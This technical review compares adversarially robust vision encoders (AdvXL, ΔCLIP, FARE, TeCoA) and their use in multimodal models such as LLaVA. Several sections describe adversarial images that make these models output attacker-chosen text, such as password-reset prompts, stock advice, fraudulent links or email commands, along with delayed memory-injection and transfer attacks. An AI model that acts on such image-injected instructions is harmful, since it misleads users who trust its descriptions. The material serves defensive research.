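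AdvXL saves computation by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks. A vision transformer's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches in an image. With 14-pixel patches, an 84-pixel image has 36 patches, a 224-pixel image has 256 and a 336-pixel image has 576. If each PGD step and the weight update again count as one pass each, an image's cost is roughly its patches times its passes. For AdvXL's largest models, this gives:

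| Stage | Images seen | Patches per image | PGD steps | Patches × passes, per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 84 pixels | 5.12 billion | 36 | 2 | 108 | 553 billion |
| Fine-tuning, 224 pixels | 38.4 million | 256 | 3 | 1,024 | 39 billion |
| Fine-tuning, 336 pixels | 6.4 million | 576 | 3 | 2,304 | 15 billion |

The total is 607 billion. Attacking all 5.12 billion images with three steps at 336 pixels would come to 11.8 trillion, or 19 times as much, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' estimate of about 20. If "full resolution" meant 224 pixels, the saving would be about ninefold. The count leaves out some computation, such as comparing patches with one another. Even so, both the count and the paper's own figures show that the full schedule needs 49% more computation than a lighter one with one PGD step in pretraining and no 336-pixel stage.

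Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL applies CLIP's contrastive loss to attacked images and uses the text encoder of an existing CLIP-style model to produce the targets. The text encoder stays frozen, as in TeCoA, but the targets come from hundreds of millions of different captions instead of 1,000 class names. The two later stages fine-tune the model on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcuts on a smaller model, ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet. Pretraining at 224 pixels gave 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Pretraining at 112 pixels needed a quarter of the computation and gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the patches reduced computation by the same amount but gave only 67.3% and 46.5%, probably because it removes more of a picture's content than shrinking does. Using three PGD steps in pretraining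 instead of one doubled the computation, left robust accuracy at 52.5% and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

The short stage at higher resolution is essential. Without it, the model pretrained at 112 pixels had 68.5% clean accuracy and only 39.3% robust accuracy.

### The ImageNet record

AdvXL's largest model, ViT-g/14, reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under the full AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous best model scored 78.9% and 59.6%. AdvXL used about 16 times as much computation as that model. The smaller ViT-H/14 had the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy, and used less than two thirds of the largest model's computation.

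The models also resisted types of attack that their training hadn't included. An ℓ2 attack limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, rather than the change to each pixel value. Under an ℓ2 attack with radius 2, ViT-g/14 kept 70.4% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model tested. Under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values, it kept 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

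These results aren't zero-shot, because the last training stages used ImageNet, so they should be compared with those of conventional robust classifiers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench in July 2026. The best had 62.1% robust accuracy, and none had clean accuracy above 81.5%. AdvXL evidently isn't on the list, although Wang and colleagues tested it on RobustBench's set of 5,000 images. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer a good guide to the state of the art. AdvXL's 71.0% appears to remain the highest published result. The project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, links to both models' weights, so others can check the result.

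### How much do data, training time and size each contribute?

AdvXL's experiments partly separate these factors. The table includes ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images. Every model also trained on ordinary ImageNet, and robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Encoder | Additional data | Images seen in pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
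|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

More varied images added 1.1 points of robust accuracy for the same amount of training. Training three times as long on them added 2.2 points, and using the larger encoder added another 2.2. When trained only on ImageNet, the larger encoder was no more robust than the smaller one (54.8% compared with 55.0%), so a larger encoder seems to help only when there is enough data.

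The largest gain, 7.7 points, came from replacing ImageNet-21K with DataComp-1B, a filtered set of about 1.3 billion web images with captions. The encoder and image size stayed the same, but the model also processed 6.5 times as many images during training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of web data from that of longer training.

### From a classifier to a complete CLIP

AdvXL produces ImageNet classifiers, whereas ΔCLIP remains a general image-text model. Wang and colleagues, including some of the AdvXL researchers, introduced ΔCLIP in *Double Visual Defense* in January 2025. They trained its vision encoder with an adversarial version of CLIP's contrastive loss, which AdvFLYP later used for fine-tuning. The attack makes the images in a batch match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to restore the correct pairs.

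The text encoder first trains on clean data and then stays frozen. Half the captions are the original web texts from DataComp-1B, and an AI model wrote the other half to describe the pictures more fully. ΔCLIP also adds a captioning loss from the earlier model CoCa, which rewards the network for writing the caption as well as matching it. Wang and colleagues say this improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments, but they give no figures. They also don't report a test of the synthetic captions.

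Training has three stages. The last column applies the same count of patches and passes as before.

| Images seen | Image width | Patches per image | PGD steps | Training radius | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 billion | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 52% |
| 512 million | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 28% |
| 128 million | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 20% |

The last stage handles 2% of the images but takes a fifth of the computation. Training entirely at 336 pixels with four PGD steps would have taken almost nine times as much computation as the three-stage schedule. That schedule takes about 3.5 times as much computation as the same three stages would without attacks.

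Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's AI processors. The 512 refers to processor cores, two per chip, so the run used 256 chips, or about 1,800 chip-days. Fine-tuning takes far less computation. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that fine-tuning the smaller ViT-L/14 took about six days on four Nvidia A100 chips, or 24 chip-days. ΔCLIP needed roughly 500 times as much computation as FARE, based on the number of image patches and passes through the encoder, and on ΔCLIP's encoder being about twice as large.

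But FARE needs little computation because it starts from an encoder OpenAI had already trained. By the same count, training ΔCLIP's vision encoder took only about 20% more computation than OpenAI's original training of ViT-L/14. An organisation that plans to train a new CLIP anyway could therefore make it robust with moderately more computation, while fine-tuning would take much less for one that only wants to protect an existing system.

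ΔCLIP cannot directly replace OpenAI's encoder in LLaVA because it learned a new embedding space and its patch vectors have 1,280 dimensions, while LLaVA's connecting layer takes 1,024. Using it therefore required training a new version of LLaVA, called ΔLLaVA.

### Zero-shot results

Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with the ImageNet-trained TeCoA and FARE encoders on 15 datasets. They attacked 1,000 random images per dataset with the two APGD attacks, each run for 100 steps at 4/255. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the datasets and the average over all 15.

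| Dataset | CLIP ViT-L/14, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA⁴, attacked | FARE⁴, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 70.8 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 68.9 | 43.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
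| FGVC (aircraft models) | 31.6 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures) | 95.6 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 43.8 | 60.0 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 45.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 62.6 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 72.5 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 54.6 |

ΔCLIP's average robust accuracy is more than twice that of either FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴, and its accuracy on clean images is also much higher. The scores for FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ are close to those that Schlarmann and colleagues published, so the comparison doesn't depend on weakened baselines.

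On Stanford Cars, an attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by a surprisingly small 3.7 points, even though many of the cars look alike. On aircraft, which also differ in small details, the model loses a quarter of its accuracy. Clean scores cover every image in a dataset, but attacked scores cover only 1,000, so the real drop on Cars may be a little larger or smaller.

"Zero-shot" also has a weaker meaning for ΔCLIP than for FARE. ΔCLIP wasn't trained on the Stanford Cars dataset, but the billion web images used for its adversarial training probably include many captioned cars. FARE's adversarial training used only ImageNet, which has broad categories such as "sports car". ΔCLIP's robustness may therefore come more from having been trained on a wider range of subjects than from transferring better to unfamiliar ones.

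The EuroSAT results fit this view. The dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. Under attack, ΔCLIP scores 5.0% and FARE⁴ scores 11.1%, which makes neither encoder usable on such images.

### Does robustness cost clean accuracy?

Wang and colleagues claim that their models gain robustness at "little-to-no cost" in performance on clean data. Compared with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, this is nearly true. ΔCLIP's average clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower, and it scores higher on seven of the 15 datasets. It is also better at retrieval, which means matching captions to pictures and pictures to captions. On COCO, it ranks the right picture first for 49.2% of captions, compared with 36.5% for OpenAI's model, although the synthetic captions may explain part of this lead.

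However, the comparison lacks a version of ΔCLIP trained without attacks, which is needed to measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14 with about 632 million weights, roughly twice as many as ViT-L/14. It takes 336-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones and learned from 1.3 billion pairs instead of 400 million. All of these changes would normally raise clean accuracy. For example, OpenAI's 336-pixel ViT-L/14 averages 73.4% on the 15 datasets, 0.9 points more than the 224-pixel version. A ΔCLIP trained without attacks would probably do better than either, which would put the loss from adversarial training above 1.3 points.

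Conventional classifiers give a rough idea of how large the loss in clean accuracy could be. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 30 robust ImageNet models with that of ordinary models of the same architecture. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, although one was slightly more accurate. Nearly all of them were trained without additional data, so web-scale training may well reduce the loss.

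On ImageNet-A, one of its two weakest clean results, ΔCLIP scores 46.1%, almost 25 points less than OpenAI's smaller model. But OpenCLIP, an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million public web pairs, scores only 46.5%. Most of the gap seems to come from OpenAI's private training data, as Wang and colleagues suggest, although ΔCLIP's larger encoder and larger images should have given it an advantage over OpenCLIP.

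On EuroSAT, OpenCLIP scores 62.3%, almost the same as OpenAI's model and 24.5 points higher than ΔCLIP. Adversarial training is the more likely cause of the gap here. Robust encoders may ignore fine detail that distinguishes types of land, but ΔCLIP does well on close-up textures, so this can't be the full explanation.

The claim is reasonable guidance for choosing between ΔCLIP and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that adversarial pretraining has almost no downside.

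### Do the fine-tuned encoders overfit to ImageNet?

Wang and colleagues attribute ΔCLIP's lead to short fine-tuning making CLIP overfit severely to ImageNet, whose pictures are not varied enough. Results on clean images support this. Compared with OpenAI's CLIP, TeCoA⁴ loses less than 1 point on ImageNet, but 29 on ObjectNet and 51 on ImageNet-A. FARE⁴ loses 5, 25 and 47 points on the same three datasets.

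Overfitting to ImageNet can't explain the results under attack on ImageNet itself, though, because an overfitted encoder should still do well there. TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ were trained on attacked ImageNet images and ΔCLIP had no ImageNet fine-tuning, yet ΔCLIP leads them on attacked ImageNet by 17.5 and 24.6 points. On the other 14 datasets, ΔCLIP's average lead over TeCoA⁴ grows to 30.4 points. Overfitting might explain the additional 13 points, but the rest must have other causes.

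Most obviously, web-scale adversarial pretraining adds more training. ΔCLIP processed 5.76 billion attacked images, about 2,250 times as many as FARE and TeCoA. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) pointed out that FARE trains for only two epochs to protect what CLIP already knows, which also limits how robust it can become.

Changing the training images without adding much training seems to help little. In the TRAG experiments, FARE was slightly less robust when fine-tuned on captioned web images than on ImageNet. More varied images may help only with far more training than a fine-tuning run provides.

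Encoder and image size probably account for a smaller part of the lead. In AdvXL's experiments, moving from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 added 2.2 points of robust accuracy when both were trained on ImageNet-21K. Wang and colleagues also list an earlier robust classifier that gained 1.7 points under AutoAttack when its test image size increased from 224 to 336 pixels. If similar gains apply to ΔCLIP, they explain about 4 points of its 17.5-point lead over TeCoA⁴ on ImageNet. The larger training radius in ΔCLIP's last stage may also have helped, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

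### Attempts to separate the factors

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues also tested how well different robust encoders fit into CLIP's embedding space. They trained a single linear layer to map each encoder's output to CLIP's embedding of the same ImageNet image, then tested zero-shot classification under a 10-step PGD attack at 1/255. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet, such as ViT-B and ResNet-101, stayed below 60% on every dataset, while the two AdvXL models kept much more of their robustness.

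In their 2026 study, Malik and colleagues repeated the test with more encoders, including the larger ConvNeXt-L, and found the same pattern. They concluded that the decisive factor is large-scale adversarial pretraining on images with text, and that scale without text isn't enough. The evidence supports only part of this conclusion, because the encoders trained without captions had also seen about a thousandth as many different images, and most were much smaller. Testing the role of text would require adversarial pretraining on a billion images without their captions.

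The same study does rule out encoder size as an explanation in one setting. LLaVA was much more robust with a web-pretrained robust encoder than with FARE⁴, even though both encoders were ViT-L/14 size.

A similar test is possible for zero-shot classification. Wang, Xie and colleagues released the main ΔCLIP model, *delta clip h14 336*, under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. A smaller model, *delta clip l14 224*, has the same encoder size and image size as FARE⁴. Attacking the smaller model and FARE⁴ on the same images would leave the data, amount and method of training as the main differences.

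## Does swapping in a robust encoder protect a multimodal language model?

Replacing CLIP with a robust encoder gives a multimodal language model substantial but incomplete protection, even when nothing else in the system changes. With FARE⁴, attackers who change pixels by at most 4/255 can no longer make LLaVA output the exact text they want, but they can still make its captions and answers much worse. The swap also makes LLaVA perform worse on ordinary images, especially when it has to read text.

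### How an image can dictate the answer

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, showed that changes of 1/255, the smallest that a normal image file can store, can make OpenFlamingo output a sentence chosen by the attacker. After 500 APGD steps at 1/255, OpenFlamingo wrote "Please reset your password" for 52% of the COCO photographs they attacked. At 4/255, it did so for all of them. For a longer sentence about vaccine side effects, the attack succeeded 4% of the time at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255.

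Dictating a sentence takes far more computation than spoiling a caption. Schlarmann and Hein attacked 100 photographs at 1/255 with different numbers of steps:

| APGD steps | Caption score after an untargeted attack (CIDEr) | Success of a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

OpenFlamingo normally scores about 84 on this task. At 4/255, 500 steps of the untargeted attack lowered its score to 1.7, below the score of about 3 that real captions get when paired with the wrong photographs.

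The victims are honest users who ask an assistant about someone else's image. The assistant usually describes pictures reliably, so they have little reason to doubt a false warning or a link to a fraudulent website. If the assistant can also send email, the attacker's text may be a command that it carries out. Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker, because one image can reach many people and the attacker can test images before publishing and discard those that fail.

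Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Schlarmann and Hein (2026) made images that let a model respond normally until the user asks about a particular topic, such as which stock to buy. The model then gives the attacker's recommendation, sometimes more than 25 turns after the user shared the image. The attack worked on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and images made on Qwen3-VL also worked on fine-tuned versions of it. None of these models uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so the published FARE encoders can't be swapped directly into them.

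### The drop-in test

In February 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues tested robust encoders in LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B. They replaced only the vision encoder, leaving the language models and connecting layers unchanged. They used two captioning tasks, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering tasks, VQAv2 and TextVQA. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading text in the picture.

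The clean scores cover all available examples, and the attacked scores cover 500 random images per task. The attacker computes gradients through the whole system, including the robust encoder, and uses the most computation on images that resist attacks that need less. The table gives LLaVA's average over the four tasks.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
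| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The original LLaVA is useless under attack, and every robust encoder improves on it greatly. An attack at 4/255 still removes 60% of FARE⁴'s clean score, leaving it with about a third of the original LLaVA's score on clean images.

These averages combine CIDEr scores, which can exceed 100, with percentages of correct answers, so captioning affects them more. Nearly all of FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 comes from captioning. FARE⁴ scores 40.9 on COCO and TeCoA⁴ scores 35.3, but TeCoA⁴ does slightly better on VQAv2, with 31.7% compared with 30.5% for FARE⁴.

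OpenFlamingo shows the same pattern with lower scores. At 4/255, its average is 0.4 with CLIP, 13.7 with TeCoA⁴ and 14.3 with FARE⁴. Its clean averages with the same encoders are 53.0, 41.9 and 47.5.

Wang and colleagues, who developed ΔCLIP, repeated the LLaVA tests with different random images. At 4/255, they measured COCO scores of 4.4 with CLIP, 41.1 with TeCoA⁴ and 52.8 with FARE⁴. In their tests, too, FARE⁴ was better at captions under attack, while TeCoA⁴ was marginally better on both question-answering tasks. The benefit of a robust encoder is therefore well confirmed, but FARE's advantage over TeCoA under attack depends on the task.

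This test has become standard. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* used the same LLaVA model and four tasks in October 2026, again with 500 examples each. Later drop-in encoders have generally improved on FARE only a little. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* reports that DAFT, which adds captions to FARE's training, scored 1.8 CIDEr points and 1.4 points of question-answering accuracy higher than FARE at 8/255. Malik and colleagues attribute such small gains to the drop-in requirement, because an encoder that must stay close to CLIP's embeddings has less freedom to become robust. They therefore argue for training the language model around a different encoder.

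### Can the attacker still choose the words?

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on LLaVA, using six target strings and 25 images for each string. The strings included the stock advice, the link and the email command described earlier, as well as false claims about vaccines and an insult to the user. An attack counted as successful only if LLaVA's output contained the exact string.

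| Encoder in LLaVA | Successes at 2/255 | Successes at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| TeCoA² | 0 of 150 | 5 of 150 |
| FARE² | 0 of 150 | 3 of 150 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| FARE⁴ | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

This is the best result for drop-in encoders. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, so the zero success rates are unlikely to come from stopping too early. Wang and colleagues also found no successes against TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴ at 4/255, using 10 images per string and 5,000 steps. Both encoders fail more often at larger radii.

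Zero successes in 150 attempts doesn't prove that the attack is impossible. If the true success rate were 2%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 150 attempts would fail. An attacker who can try thousands of pictures might find a few that work and publish only those.

The attack can also do harm without producing the exact target sentence. In one example, LLaVA with FARE⁴ correctly described a person in a red jacket skiing down a snowy hill. After an attack aimed at the sentence about selling stocks, it described a man standing in front of a computer screen. The experiment counts this as a successful defence because the output wasn't the target sentence, even though the new caption is wrong and seems closer to the subject of finance.

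Wang and colleagues measured this kind of damage by scoring the captions that LLaVA wrote under targeted attacks at 4/255. The captions averaged 80.4 with FARE⁴ and 65.2 with TeCoA⁴, compared with 106.8 and 94.0 on clean COCO images. The size of the drop is uncertain because the attacked set is small and its images differ from those in the clean set. The attacks succeed as rarely against TeCoA⁴ as against FARE⁴, but the captions are less useful with TeCoA⁴.

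### Images made on another system

Attackers often can't compute gradients through the system they want to attack. They can instead make the adversarial image on a similar public model, which is called a transfer attack. As described earlier, images made on OpenFlamingo also ruin LLaVA's captions, and vice versa, because both systems use the same CLIP encoder. An attacker may therefore be able to target a closed product that uses a public encoder without knowing anything about its language model.

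Schlarmann and colleagues showed the same adversarial images, perturbed within a radius of 4/255, to systems with robust encoders. The table gives the resulting COCO caption scores.

| Encoder in the target system | LLaVA, images made on OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo, images made on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.5 | 8.3 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 93.5 | 65.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 108.8 | 75.7 |
| FARE² | 115.9 | 78.0 |

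With a robust encoder, the transferred images do no measurable damage. FARE⁴ scores slightly higher on them than its clean results of 102.4 and 74.1, presumably because the 500 attacked photographs were a little easier than the full set. FARE² does best because the attacker prepared the images for a different encoder, so accuracy on clean images matters more than resistance to a direct attack.

However, this protection relies on the attacker using the wrong encoder. The FARE weights are public too, so an attacker who expects FARE can prepare images on a system that contains it. If many products adopted the same FARE weights, an attacker could again study one encoder shared by them all. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't report transfer between two systems that both use FARE. Images made against FARE would probably do less harm than those made against ordinary CLIP, since even direct attacks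 on FARE are only partly successful. The transfer experiment was also untargeted, so it doesn't show how often an attack that makes one language model output an exact sentence would do the same to another.

### The price in ordinary use

Most images people give an assistant are not adversarial, so the drop in performance on clean images affects every user. The next table shows LLaVA's clean scores in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. It adds POPE, which measures whether a model reports the right objects, and SQA-I, a set of science questions with pictures.

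| Task | Original CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ | TeCoA⁴ | Relative loss with FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 | 88.3 | 11% |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 48.6 | 21% |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 8% |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 20.7 | 26% |
| POPE | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 10% |
| SQA-I | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 59.9 | 3% |

FARE preserves more of LLaVA's ability than TeCoA does on every task, which is the main reason to prefer it as a drop-in replacement. FARE² loses roughly half as much clean performance as FARE⁴ and blocked every targeted attack at 2/255, so it is a reasonable choice if the only concern is completely invisible changes.

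The drop on POPE is more serious than it looks. POPE asks whether a named object is in the picture, and half of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always answered yes would get an F1 score of 66.7. LLaVA beats that score by 17.8 points with CLIP but by only 9.6 with FARE⁴.

POPE's F1 score falls both when a model reports objects that aren't in the picture and when it misses objects that are. Researchers usually call POPE a test of hallucination, which refers only to the first kind of error. In one of Schlarmann and colleagues' examples, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answered no when asked about people in a picture that clearly showed many. The lower scores therefore show that LLaVA recognises objects less reliably, but not necessarily that it invents more of them.

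Schlarmann and colleagues concluded from the small loss on SQA-I that FARE doesn't harm reasoning. This is plausible, since the swap leaves the language model unchanged. But the questions come with a written explanation of the relevant concept, which may make the picture less important. Without a test of how well LLaVA does with no picture, the result is weak evidence about reasoning from images.

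Scores improved slightly with robust encoders on one benchmark, VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from people with visual impairments. Wang and colleagues measured 54.1% with CLIP, 55.4% with FARE⁴ and 55.7% with TeCoA⁴, even though the CLIP encoder received larger images. Many VizWiz questions have "unanswerable" among their accepted answers, so a model that gets less detail from the images might gain points by giving that answer more often.

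### Why does reading text suffer most?

TextVQA has the largest relative loss of the six tasks, and the loss appears in several other settings. In OpenFlamingo, FARE⁴ lowers the score from 23.8% to 18.6%, the largest relative drop of the four tasks. With LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter version, the score falls from 39.1% to 29.0%, the same 26% loss as with the 7-billion version. A larger language model evidently can't recover letters the encoder didn't pass on. Larger images don't solve the problem either. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ for images 336 pixels wide, and TextVQA still fell from 42.9% to 31.0%.

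One possible explanation is that FARE filters out printed letters along with adversarial noise. Nie and colleagues found that its input layer weakens fine detail as well as noise. Its first attention module also shifts away from edges and textures towards blank areas of the background. Letters consist of thin strokes and sharp edges, so they may be lost, while a train or a dog remains recognisable from its overall shape. This explanation is an inference, because Nie and colleagues didn't test text reading.

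Another explanation is that FARE learns to preserve CLIP's embeddings on ImageNet, which mostly contains photographs of objects and animals that can usually be recognised without reading text. FARE's loss also leaves out the patch vectors that LLaVA uses, so these could lose details of small print with little effect on the loss.

Two encoders help to separate these explanations. Both are large AdvXL models with adversarial pretraining on web images and captions, but only one also had adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues trained a new LLaVA model with each. LLaVA scored 42.3% on clean TextVQA images with the encoder without fine-tuning, almost as high as with ordinary CLIP, but 21.0% with the fine-tuned one. Its score on COCO captions fell proportionally much less, from 122.7 to 106.3.

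So a robust encoder can still read text in images well, and fine-tuning on ImageNet seems to cause much of the loss in that ability. AdvXL's ImageNet stage uses class labels and FARE does not, so the effect of FARE's fine-tuning may be smaller. A direct test would be to train FARE on images with a lot of text and measure its TextVQA score again.

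## What is gained by training the language model around a robust encoder?

ΔCLIP and the AdvXL encoders don't fit an existing language model, so using them in LLaVA requires training the connecting layer and the language model again. Two groups have done this, and their systems are far more robust than LLaVA with FARE⁴ and lose less performance on ordinary images. Most of the gain comes from the new encoder. Training the language model on attacked images as well adds less, and it ruins the model if the encoder is ordinary CLIP.

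### Attacking the next word

LLaVA's instruction tuning uses examples that each consist of an image x, a prompt p and an answer y. The loss is low when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability, given the image, the prompt and the correct tokens before it:

$$L(\theta,x,p,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,p)$$

Suppose the answer is "A brown dog" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. The loss is then 0.38. If an altered image changes these probabilities to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, the loss rises to 5.2.

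Wang and colleagues introduced adversarial instruction tuning in January 2025, and Malik and colleagues studied it in more detail in June 2026. The method uses this next-token loss in the usual min-max problem of adversarial training. PGD changes the image's pixels to raise the loss, and training then lowers the loss on the altered images.

The gradients pass through the language model, the connecting layer and the encoder, so the attack in training closely resembles the untargeted attacks researchers use in testing. FARE and TeCoA train without a language model.

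Both groups used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues built three systems on ΔCLIP. They trained ΔLLaVA with ordinary instruction tuning, Δ²LLaVA⁴ against three PGD steps at 4/255, and Δ²LLaVA⁸ against five steps at 8/255. Training Δ²LLaVA⁸ took about a day and a half on 32 graphics processors.

### How much does each stage add?

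Wang and colleagues tested the systems on the four tasks from the drop-in experiments, and the averages below combine all four.

| System | COCO, clean | COCO at 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2 at 8/255 | Average, clean | Average at 4/255 | Average at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 20.7 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
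| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 41.1 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 43.9 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 47.6 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 52.4 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

At 8/255, ΔLLaVA leads LLaVA with FARE⁴ by 27 points on average, and adversarial tuning adds at most another 5. ΔCLIP is also a larger encoder than FARE⁴ and takes larger images, so the 27 points aren't due to robust training alone.

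The value of adversarial tuning depends on the task. Compared with ΔLLaVA, Δ²LLaVA⁸ scores 5.3 points lower on clean VQAv2 questions and 11.3 points higher on attacked ones at 8/255. On Flickr30k captions, it scores 14 points lower on clean images and only 0.4 points higher under the same attack. Δ²LLaVA⁴ is the better compromise for small perturbations because it has the highest average of the three at 4/255 and loses only 1.5 points on clean images.

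The table uses the 224-pixel version of the CLIP encoder, with which ΔLLaVA seems slightly better than ordinary LLaVA on clean images. Wang and colleagues also ran seven clean benchmarks with the 336-pixel version, and ordinary LLaVA did slightly better on all seven. On TextVQA, ΔLLaVA scored 45.1%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary LLaVA and 27.1% for LLaVA with FARE⁴. On POPE, the scores were 84.8, 85.9 and 77.8, in the same order.

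### Forcing exact words at a larger radius

In Wang and colleagues' tests, every robust system blocked all targeted attacks at 4/255. The systems differed widely at 16/255, where the changes to the image are easier to see. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the average CIDEr score of the captions LLaVA wrote under attack. Each success rate comes from 60 attacks of 5,000 steps.

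| System | Caption score at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Caption score at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | Caption score at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ | 65.2 | 0% | 54.5 | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 80.4 | 1.7% | 57.9 | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 121.1 | 1.7% | 103.5 | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 113.3 | 0% | 91.3 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
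| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 107.8 | 0% | 94.5 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

Here adversarial tuning matters much more than the encoder. ΔLLaVA is nearly as easy to control as LLaVA with FARE⁴, while attacks on Δ²LLaVA⁸ almost always fail. The 3.3% figure is two successes in 60 attacks, although the paper's more detailed results list three. Even if the true success rate were 10%, 60 attacks would produce two or fewer successes about 5% of the time.

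Attacks on the Δ²LLaVA models also had to work differently. Wang and colleagues noticed that attack images made at 16/255 seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing, which would make the attack easier for a person to spot.

TeCoA⁴'s success rate of 26.7% is surprisingly low next to FARE⁴'s 65.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ partly ignores the image, which would make it hard to control but also unhelpful. They base this on its caption scores at 4/255, which were the lowest of all the robust systems even though no attack on a robust system succeeded at that strength. However, it also writes worse captions than FARE⁴ on clean images, so the attack does not explain all of the gap in caption scores.

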